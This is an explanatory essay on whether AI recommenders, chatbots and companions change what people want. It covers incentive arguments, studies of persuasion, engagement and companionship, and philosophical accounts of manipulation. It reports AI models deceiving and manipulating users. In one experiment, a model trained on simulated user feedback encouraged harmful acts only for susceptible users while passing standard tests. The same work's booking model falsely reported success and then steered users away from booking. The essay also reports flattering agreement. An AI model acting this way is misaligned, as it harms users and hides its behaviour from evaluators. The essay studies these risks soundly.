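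Sometimes a system changes people without benefiting from the change. *Constructive Alignment* gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast videos, which may shorten its users' attention spans. This might not raise the recommender's score, and might even lower it later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out more generally that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences does not prohibit it from changing them. Removing that incentive also does not give the system an incentive to keep preferences as they are, which is often good, since people's preferences should be free to develop.

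### Comparing old numbers with new ones

The real-time objective adds a person's values before a change to her values afterwards, so it treats them as being on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong if the scales differ. Suppose Ann at first values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence gives her a new outlook, in which she values being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. If the system leaves her alone, she returns to her old outlook.

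With either outlook, Ann would rather be left alone. Leaving her alone for all ten steps earns 50. But a system that maximises the real-time objective influences her at every step except the last, for a total of 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. It acts against her wishes at nine of the ten steps because being frustrated with the new outlook scores higher than being satisfied with the old one.

This might be defensible if the numbers measured how good each moment was for her, since the new outlook might be so cheerful that even its frustrations are better than her old pleasures. But a system can't infer this from her choices. Her new values are her old ones with 20 added to each, and adding the same amount to every option never changes which one she chooses. The extra 135 might come entirely from how somebody set up the scale.

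One remedy is to rescale each outlook so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Ann's two outlooks then become identical, and the system leaves her alone. It also leaves Bob alone, if we suppose that the original Bob likes inaction best. Inaction then scores 1 at every step, while influence scores 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so the total for influence is always 1 lower.

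The conspiracy example therefore depends on counting the conspiracy theorist's favourite outcome as 100 better than the original Bob's. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of numbers matters, and defend the numbers as ones that a method for learning rewards might plausibly produce. That is a fair defence of the example as a warning about such methods, but the example gives weaker support to the claim that the real-time objective would lead a system to convert Bob even if it measured his preferences properly.

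But a common scale would not remove the incentive that Russell describes. Suppose the thing Ann wants most scores 1 but is out of reach, and the best available thing scores 0.4. The system earns 4 over ten steps if it leaves her as she is. If it can make her love something it can easily supply, it earns 9, even if it earns nothing on the step when it changes her. We could remove this incentive by giving a score of 1 to the best thing currently available, but then a starving man with no food would count as fully satisfied.

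### Fanatics and yes-men

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, hoped the scaling problem might provide a way to detect manipulation. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, he considers a system that is meant to satisfy human preferences but can also change them through drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. It would do best by getting people to adopt whichever goal it could score highest on.

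Suppose a system that can change what people want scores 10 for satisfying someone devoted to chess and 8 for satisfying someone devoted to gardening. It will make people devoted to chess. If we double every score for gardening, it will make them devoted to gardening instead, because 16 is more than 10. Doubling the scores would make no difference if the system couldn't change what people want, since it would still do its best for each gardener or chess player. Armstrong proposed making small changes to the scoring and checking whether people ended up with different values. If they did, the system was probably shaping those values instead of learning them.

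He then saw a flaw in the idea. The system could also make people agree to anything it suggests. It would have an incentive to do this under many scoring rules, so changing the scores wouldn't change the kind of person it produced, and the test wouldn't detect the problem.

Yes-men seem worse off than fanatics. A chess fanatic still wants something in particular and can complain if the system doesn't supply it, but a yes-man has no standard of his own that the system could fail to meet.

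Both cases are extreme, but it is easy to imagine a milder yes-man, such as a listener who used to choose her own music and now accepts whatever the service plays next.

### When the incentive exists

The argument applies only to a system that can affect what people want. Carroll and colleagues call a person's reward function uninfluenceable if it would develop in the same way whatever the system did. No objective can create an influence incentive when the reward function is uninfluenceable. Few systems that talk to people or choose what they see are likely to have no effect at all on what those people want. But if the effect is small, changing what people want may add less satisfaction than is lost in doing so.

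The system also has to learn that changing what people want raises their satisfaction, either by trying such changes in training or from records of what happened when other systems or people tried them. A method that takes a year to work is hard to find in training that covers only single evenings. Carroll and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether recommenders in use have found harmful long-term strategies. They also note that most recommenders at the time optimised only short-term results, though some may have optimised over longer periods than they appeared to.

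Finally, the score has to come from people as they are after the change. In practice it often measures clicks or sales, so the change may suit the company more than the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of what its users want. For example, a shop's assistant could teach Ann to want expensive fruit, then sell it to her and truthfully say that she asked for it.

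But a higher score can have other causes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes changing what a user is interested in from changing which people use the service. Suppose half of a site's readers like celebrity gossip and rate it 8 out of 10, while the other half rate it 2, so the average is 5. If the site shows only gossip and everyone who dislikes it leaves, the average rises to 8, although nobody's tastes have changed.

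## What has been measured of AI systems changing what people want?

Much of the evidence on whether AI systems change what people want concerns things that usually go along with preferences, rather than preferences themselves, so it leaves room for other explanations. For example, a gossip site's average rating can rise because its critics have left, without anyone's taste changing. Or suppose Ann starts using a shopping assistant, and a month later she buys bananas instead of apples. Her behaviour has changed, and she may also have come to believe that apples are bad for her teeth, or feel more content with her shopping, but she may still prefer apples.

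To find out, we could wait a while and then offer her both fruits at the same price, without the assistant. If she took the banana, we could correct anything false the assistant had told her and offer the choice again, to see whether her tastes had changed or only her beliefs. This test would be slow and expensive. It is much easier to count purchases, read transcripts or ask people how they feel.

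### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a version of Claude rate the conversations on a scale from "none" to "severe". In a set that people also rated, over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

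They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions go against those values. Of the three, distorted value judgements come closest to a change in what someone wants. In one of their examples, a woman has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and thinks the forest matters, but talking to an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs first. They use "values" to mean lasting principles rather than shallow preferences, so a switch from apples to bananas wouldn't count.

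A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values were before the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, that potential exists when a user hands moral questions over to the AI. Someone who regularly asks it whether she is a good person would count as a moderate case, and someone who trusts only its ethical guidance as a severe one. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who could influence patients a great deal but may do so entirely for their good. A severe rating measures how far a user relied on Claude's judgement, and the user's own values may not have changed at all.

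Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100 conversations. The table gives this and the other rates per 100,000 conversations. Its last two columns compare users' approval with the overall rate, using a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down.

| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Approval, moderate or severe potential | Approval, signs of actual distortion |
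|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 76 | 48 | higher | higher |
| Value judgements | 48 | none found | higher | lower |
| Actions | 17 | 18 | higher | lower |

(The count of actual distortions includes conversations with only moderate potential, which is why it can exceed the count of severe ones.)

These rates are low partly because people often use Claude for work. Software development made up about 40 per cent of conversations, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The figure was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent each for health and for society and culture. In a typical case, a user asks whether her partner's behaviour is acceptable, and Claude calls the partner manipulative and tells her to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them. If Ann asked whether Ben was being selfish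 about the honeymoon and accepted Claude's answer that he was, she might come to care less about pleasing him. The study could record that she asked and agreed, but not what she had wanted before.

Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgements in the December sample, but they looked mostly for expressions of regret or resentment, such as a user saying that she should have trusted her intuition. Someone whose values had changed completely would have no reason to regret acting on the new ones, so the method can detect a change in values only when the change is incomplete or wears off during the conversation. False beliefs are easier to detect, because a reader can see that a conspiracy theory is false even when the user is content to believe it. Most of the users who had adopted such beliefs went on believing them.

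This may also explain the pattern of approval. Users who had come to believe something false still liked the conversation, while those who regretted sending a message that Claude had written did not. The higher approval of conversations with mere potential is harder to interpret, because people who rate conversations may differ from other users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, if users disliked handing over their judgement, we would expect some sign of it in the ratings.

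In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the personal topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was newer models, more vulnerable users, or people becoming readier to confide in a chatbot.

### Training for approval

If people approve of such conversations, training a system on their approval could make matters worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a language model that was small even by the standards of the time. Its developer had already trained it to be safe, and they trained it further on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by language models. In one setting, these users told a chatbot therapist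 that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and gave it a thumbs up if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then changed the simulation so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded this kind of encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

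The most instructive case of redirection involves a model trained on user feedback to help book tickets. When the booking tool failed, users tended to give a thumbs down if the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but began steering users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Nobody had told it to weaken users' wish to travel, and this was harder to detect than the lie.

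However, the users were simulated, with their weaknesses built in. The model learned to find users who would reward bad advice rather than to make sensible users gullible. The experiment also did not support the theoretical prediction that looking further ahead increases the incentive to change people. Training over as many as ten steps produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, though Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

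More recent experiments suggest that the influence of human approval is less uniform than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or questioned. The study first examined three large collections of answers that people had compared in pairs. In two of them, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which drew on people in five countries, the margin was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and agreeing was therefore harmless. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

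They also trained a small model using an automated judge. When the judge's instructions stressed values like supportiveness and social harmony, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when the instructions played those values down. But they had picked these values because they thought them likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Giving a model a profile of the user had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

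All of these figures describe how models behave. The models answered messages written in advance, so there was no user whose mind could change. Flattery is also nearly the opposite of redirection, because a flatterer adopts the user's opinion instead of supplying a new one. Flattery might still affect what people want by making them surer of it, but testing that would require an experiment on people.

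### Engagement in the field

Meta has trained chatbots to be engaging and tested them in experiments on users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The training score came mainly from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. To help select training examples, the developers also used models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They then randomly assigned users to the old or new version and compared the two groups for a week.

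Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased both the share of people using the characters, by up to 8.8 per cent, and how much those people used them, by up to 19.4 per cent. The exception was trained too hard. It did extremely well by its own scoring model, but real users put slightly less effort into it than into the previous version.

A company can train a system for engagement and get more of it from real people, but this doesn't show that the people have changed. Someone may talk longer to a better character simply because she enjoys it more. She may also have acquired a taste for such conversations, or a habit she doesn't much like. One test would be to let one group use a more engaging version for a week and another group a less engaging one, then give both the same version. If the first group still talked more, the earlier version would probably have changed something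 about them. Even then, the change might be a habit rather than a preference.

Experiments on social media feeds have measured feelings and attitudes as well as behaviour. The experiment on X slightly changed people's feelings, while switching people on Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This null result is some evidence that ranking does not quickly transform people's politics. It is weaker evidence about the effects of ranking over years, because the participants were already used to the ranked feed. If that feed had changed what they wanted, a period without it might not have reversed the change.

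### Persuasion and how long it lasts

AI systems used for persuasion can change people's minds in about a quarter of an hour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The best human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win £1,000.

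People who talked to the debaters moved 8.3 points further towards the policy than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to an AI moved another 4.6 points. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

Agreeing that a government should adopt a policy is close to preferring that it does, so this is better evidence about preferences than time spent chatting. But the change seems to have come mostly through beliefs. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a persuader was. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.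 In terms of Jeffrey's model, the participants may have valued the same outcomes as before but changed their estimates of which policy would bring them about.

That would be unobjectionable if the claims were true, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. Some participants may therefore have ended up supporting a policy that served their values worse, like Ann when someone lies to her about whether a banana is ripe.

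The last experiment measured behaviour. People talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser and could then give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. This doesn't show that people came to care more about children. They may have cared already and learned what a donation could do, or found it awkward to refuse.

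In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after the conversation.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was statistically significant, though its confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' remaining effect was not significant. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could not detect an effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on a new decision to donate.

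Most of the change was temporary, but some of it lasted for months after a single conversation with a stranger. People talk to assistants far more often than that, but nobody can work out the effect of a hundred conversations from the effect of one, because later ones might add to it, only restore what had faded, or bore people. The persuaders had also been told to persuade, so the experiments show what such systems can do but don't measure their effect in ordinary use, such as when someone asks for help with a recipe.

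*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises other studies in which AI systems changed people's views. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These were changes of belief, and most people would consider them improvements. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a policy question, and their own views shifted. This is closer to what an ordinary assistant might do by accident, since the participants were trying to write something, not to have a debate.

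### Companions

AI companions are the closest thing in use to the ideal partners in Yudkowsky's story. People who want company, and may not get it from others, get a program that is always available and doesn't get tired of them. Users usually choose the companion themselves, so it is a substitute rather than redirection unless its makers or its training also draw them away from other people.

Talking to an AI companion seems to make people feel better in the short run. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues in which it relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and feeling heard partly explained the relief. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion also relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The same review describes a six-week study in which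 college students assigned a wellness companion reported better emotional and general well-being than those who weren't.

How AI companions compare with people depends on who the people are. In another study that the review describes, participants texted every day with either an AI companion or a randomly chosen student in their age group, and texting with the student reduced loneliness more. This is striking because the student was a stranger and the chatbot was meant to be supportive. But the human pairs had briefly met face to face first, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

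Relieving the feeling of loneliness can leave the want behind it unsatisfied. If Dan wants friends, and a companion makes him feel less lonely, he is in something like Parfit's position after the false letter, except that he knows the truth. He may also have less reason to go out and find friends. Whether companions keep people from each other is therefore a separate question about behaviour.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week study that randomly assigned people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But participants chose how much time to spend, and someone whose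 friends are away that month may both feel lonely and talk to a chatbot more, without either causing the other. Loneliness and socialising both fell across the whole group, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could have caused these changes.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounts for the link. This would be expected if companions displaced friends, but the link alone does not establish that, because people whose friendships are already failing may be more likely to stay with a companion.

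The evidence on dependence is mixed. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared an active-use group with a baseline-use group. The active users' scores for withdrawal-related dependence rose by about 18 per cent. Scores for failing to cut down on AI use rose by a similar amount in the baseline group but did not rise among the active users. If active use simply made people dependent, we would expect both scores to have risen among the active users. The study also supports earlier findings that emotional use of chatbots may improve people's relationships with each other.

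Its participants considered statements about beliefs, such as "I believe AI can replace the need for human emotional and social support", about feelings, such as becoming attached to AI, and about behaviour, such as spending less time with friends and family. Dan could agree with all of them and still prefer a friend. He might talk to an AI companion every evening because his friends have moved away, but switch it off if one of them rang. Another man might keep talking to his companion and leave his friends' calls unanswered. The two men may spend the same number of hours with their companions and be equally free of loneliness, but only the second seems to have come to prefer the companion.

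Some of Claude's users sound like each of these men. Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment in about one conversation in 1,200, including long romantic relationships with names and anniversaries. Some users said they couldn't find anyone in real life, and others favoured the AI over human relationships. These users stated their preferences directly, which loneliness scores don't capture. But one conversation isn't enough to tell whether the AI produced the preference, or whether the person had given up on other people years before and would have preferred a pet to them too.

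### Lasting change and its cause

To show that a companion had changed what Dan wants, researchers would first have to find out how he ranks an evening with friends against an evening with a chatbot. They would then have to randomly assign people to use a companion or not, take it away after some months, wait, and offer a real choice between the two evenings. Asking Dan while he still uses it would not be enough, since he might answer out of habit or loyalty. They would also have to track people who dropped out, because if everyone who disliked the companion left, those who remained would seem to have grown fond of it.

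Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants and waited a long time to follow up, but each participant had only one short conversation about politics or charity. Meta's experiments lasted a week. Four weeks with a chatbot is longer, but may still be too short for tastes that form as slowly as Griffin's taste for caviar.

Even if a change lasted, the system's objective might not have caused it. A companion trained only to be truthful might also change what Dan wants, because a patient listener is pleasant whatever its developers were aiming at. Testing the objective's effect would require two companions that differed only in what their training rewarded, such as the length of a conversation for one and what users thought of it a month later for the other. If only the first drew people away from their friends, the objective would be the likely cause. Sharma and colleagues made a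 small comparison of this kind, but among replies rather than people. They used a standard scoring model, of the sort that guides Claude's training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. On this evidence, the scoring did not create the problem, but it would not have removed it either.

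It is also easy to overlook influence that keeps people as they are. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model a user whose values adapt to her circumstances while an assistant pulls her back towards its record of what she used to value. This is mathematics and simulation, not measurement. Leaving out chance and the influence of other people, it comes to

V(t+1) = V(t) + w(E − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t))

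V is what the user values, E is what would suit her circumstances, M is the assistant's record of her values, and w and α are the strengths of the two pulls. Suppose Ann loves the mountains, but her knees are getting worse. On a scale from 0 (loving the mountains) to 10 (loving the sea), she starts at 0, and each month her circumstances move her a tenth of the remaining way towards 10. On her own, she would reach 2.7 after three months. If an assistant keeps suggesting mountain holidays, with a pull of 0.3 and a record that closes a tenth of the gap to her current values each month, she reaches only 2.0 in the same time.

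Compared with the inaction baseline, the assistant has held Ann back. But a study that gave everyone an assistant and measured them before and after would show that she had moved towards the sea while using it. That change might well be attributed to the assistant, even though the assistant had slowed it down.

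## When is changing a person's preferences manipulation?

Even if a study established that a system had changed what Ann wants, we wouldn't know whether it had wronged her, because friends and books change what people want too. The usual complaint is that the system manipulated her, but philosophers disagree about which ways of influencing people are wrong.

It helps to compare different methods that have the same result. Ann is choosing a holiday, and her travel agent, Leo, earns a bonus if she goes to the sea. He could tell her, truthfully, that rain is forecast in the mountains. He could put pictures of beaches beside everything she reads for months, so that she warms to the sea without noticing why. He could send her a booking form with the seaside hotel already ticked, or tell her, without believing it, that people with her good taste choose the sea. He could secretly remove the best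 mountain hotels from her search results, or put a drug in her tea to make her love the sea. In each case she comes to prefer the sea, goes there and enjoys it.

An account of manipulation should explain why few people would object to the forecast and nearly everyone would object to the drug. It should also help decide which of the four methods in between are manipulative.

### Hidden influence and damaged reasoning

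*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), an influential account, defines manipulation as hidden influence, or more fully as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it if she tried. Persuasion and coercion are open, so she can take them into account when she decides. People who discover the manipulation feel played, because they didn't understand their own motives at the time.

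But some manipulation seems open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. The parents know what the teenager is doing and why, and they give in anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. This may be true of many guilt trips, but the teenager isn't trying to hide anything. Other philosophers say only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the parents know the teenager's intention too.

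AI researchers still often use the hidden-influence account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. This is sensible for an experiment on exposing hidden objectives, but as a general definition it would not cover an AI companion that openly sulked whenever its user wanted to go out.

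An older idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers the drug but not the teenager, whose parents think about the request before they give in. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation includes too much. A gruesome picture of the effects of smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, but it isn't obviously manipulative.

One could reply that feelings are part of reasoning well, and that the picture makes the smoker feel as strongly about the danger as he should. This seems right, but then we have to know which feelings are appropriate. The encyclopedia describes a more careful version by the philosopher Massimo Renzo, in which manipulators use a person's reasoning against her rather than switching it off. They interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. On this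 view the picture is acceptable if it helps the smoker respond to a reason he already has. Which reasons count remains unclear, since what is good for a person, what she believes is good for her and what is morally right can all differ.

### Faulty states of mind and careless influence

Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposed a different account in 1996. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The ideals are those of the person exerting the influence, so someone who passes on a falsehood he believes is mistaken rather than manipulative.

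Klenk gives a counterexample in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Mark is a horrible cook, and he tells his wife to eat the food he has made or he will hurt himself. This seems manipulative, but her beliefs about him may be true and her alarm appropriate. Noggle has since widened his account, and now holds that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, which can include acting against their better judgement. That explains the case of the parents who buy the phone while thinking it unwise, but it explains Mark's wife less well, because if she believes the threat, she may judge that eating the food is best.

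Klenk thinks Mark is manipulative because he chooses a threat that works without caring whether it helps his wife see a good reason to eat. On Klenk's test, an influencer manipulates someone if he would have used the same method even if it had not revealed reasons to that person. He may do so without realising it, as people often do when they sulk.

This account seems too broad. In one of Klenk's examples, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Klenk says she manipulates the voters, even though they draw a reasonable conclusion from those arguments. He can reply that manipulation isn't always wrong. Lovers and parents of young children do it, and Klenk thinks it becomes less acceptable as the person being manipulated becomes better able to respond to reasons. This reply is consistent, but it means that he uses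 "manipulation" for more than wrongful influence, so we still need an explanation of when carelessness wrongs someone.

Klenk adds a second condition, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, and he counts failing either condition as manipulation. Taken strictly, this means that a friend who sincerely tried to explain why the sea would suit Ann, but explained it badly, would count as a manipulator. The first condition seems closer to what Klenk has in mind.

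### Six ways to sell a seaside holiday

The table applies the four accounts to Leo's methods. It supposes that he cares only about his bonus and would use anything that worked.

| Leo's method | Hidden influence | Subverting reason | Faulty state of mind | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True forecast | no | no | no | yes |
| Repeated exposure | yes | yes | depends on Leo's view | yes |
| Default | probably | probably | disputed | yes |
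| Flattery | only if she doesn't see through it | yes | yes | yes |
| Secret filtering | yes | disputed | yes | yes |
| Drug | yes | yes | unclear | yes |

The last column depends on Leo rather than on what he does to Ann. If he had told her about the rain because he wanted her to choose with the facts in front of her, Klenk would not call it manipulation. Yet Ann would have heard the same sentence and had the same reason to believe it. Leo's indifference may be a fault in him, but it is hard to see how it wrongs her when all he has given her is a useful fact. (True statements can mislead, of course. If Leo told her about every recent accident in the mountains and none at sea, he would give her a false idea of the risks.)

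The hidden-influence account gives a different verdict on flattery from the others. If Ann knows that Leo says this to everyone but can't help being pleased, his influence isn't hidden, so on that account it isn't manipulation. On the others it is, because Leo is still appealing to her vanity as a reason for choosing a hotel.

The dispute about the default is partly a dispute about what Leo intends. As Klenk points out, a cafeteria manager who gives healthy food the best place wants people to eat salad, and doesn't aim to put them in a faulty state of mind. Noggle, as Klenk reports, thinks that nudges of this sort are manipulative because they fail to draw attention to facts that are true and relevant. Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria case plausibly manipulative too, since it works outside people's awareness, but they add that a good enough result might justify it. (Whether steering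 people for their own good is objectionable is a question about paternalism.)

Defenders of defaults often say that something has to be ticked, or some food has to be at eye level. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival out of the doors just before they close. Even if Leo has to send a form with some hotel ticked, he doesn't have to choose the one that pays him best.

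Secret filtering is harder to classify. Ann reasons well about the hotels she can see. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and distorts how she chooses among them, which suggests that filtering isn't manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender may exert coercive power when it hides results from a user who relies on it. But people generally know when someone is coercing them, whereas Ann doesn't know that any hotels are missing and thinks there are no better ones in the mountains.

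The encyclopedia describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital, where the psychiatrist doesn't believe him but has to admit him under the hospital's rules. The man has tricked the officer but only manoeuvred the psychiatrist. If Leo announced that he no longer sold mountain holidays, he would limit Ann's options as the man limits the psychiatrist's, and she could go to another agent. By filtering in secret, he deceives her as the man deceives the officer. The main objection is therefore to the false belief he gives her rather than to the shorter list.

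Surprisingly, the faulty-state account has trouble with the drug. Ann's new love of the sea isn't a false belief, and loving the sea isn't inappropriate. If Leo sincerely thinks everyone should love it, the drug has improved her by his standards. Noggle could say that a desire is faulty if nothing the person has learned or experienced supports it. That seems right about the drug, but it moves the fault from the desire to its history, which brings the account closer to the view that manipulation subverts reason.

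The pictures of beaches raise the same problem in a milder form. Someone who grows up by the sea may come to love it just by seeing it every day, and nobody has manipulated her. Leo's pictures might have the same effect on Ann, but he arranged that effect for his own benefit and kept it from her. Ann could therefore have a complaint against Leo without any reason to distrust her love of the sea.

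None of the four accounts gives the most plausible verdict in every row, and perhaps no definition could. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has several typical features, such as secrecy, exploiting people's weaknesses and having effects they don't want, and that no set of these is both necessary and sufficient. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we needn't agree on a definition. We can ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, and whether influence with that feature is objectionable. In the filtering case the feature is a false belief, in the drug case it is that Ann's judgement played no part, and in the flattery case it is that Leo gave her a bad reason.

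A loss of autonomy might underlie all these complaints, and Susser and colleagues think it is the deepest harm that hidden influence does. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes this, arguing that people can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, and that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs empirical testing. The encyclopedia gives an example in which manipulation seems to support autonomy. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may be right to do it, but an honest way of helping her would have been better, so manipulation seems to be wrong in some way even when it serves what a person has chosen for herself.

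### Manipulation without a manipulator

Suppose that, instead of Leo, software tries thousands of versions of a booking page and keeps those that lead more people to book a trip to the sea. It might flatter customers and hide hotels although nobody told it to. If manipulation requires an intention, it isn't clear that anyone has manipulated Ann.

Even people can manipulate others without explicitly intending to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Both accounts still involve someone with motives, and the booking software may have none.

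Klenk's account seems to fit software well, since software has no concern for whether it reveals reasons. But the same is true of any inanimate object, and carelessness is a fault only in someone who could have taken care, so any fault would lie with the designers. The encyclopedia considers a similar view, on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. Noggle's original account is harder to extend to software because it depends on what the manipulator regards as ideal, and software may not regard anything as ideal.

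Carroll and colleagues approach the question by separating four things that definitions of manipulation tend to combine: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if influencing the person would raise the system's reward in training. They represent it as a path in a diagram, which in Ann's case would run

what the page shows → what Ann wants → what she books → the system's reward

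Removing any arrow removes this incentive. The incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never discover how to exploit it and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

They therefore add intent, which in their sense doesn't require consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One proposal they discuss counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and had no better option given its goals and its model of the world. This is difficult to check in a language model, because we can't inspect its model of the world. A second proposal is to ask whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose flattery stopped working on Ann. If the software then replaced the compliments with something else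 that moved her toward the sea, the flattery was probably intended.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is difficult to measure because asking users whether a system has changed them may prompt them to say yes, and even the designers may not understand how the system influences people. Carroll and colleagues also argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But a teenager who nags their parents isn't coercing them, even though the parents know about the influence and resent it.

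Harm is hard to judge against the inaction baseline, because Ann might have become more politically extreme without the system. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence on users as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that this would classify as manipulative any software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

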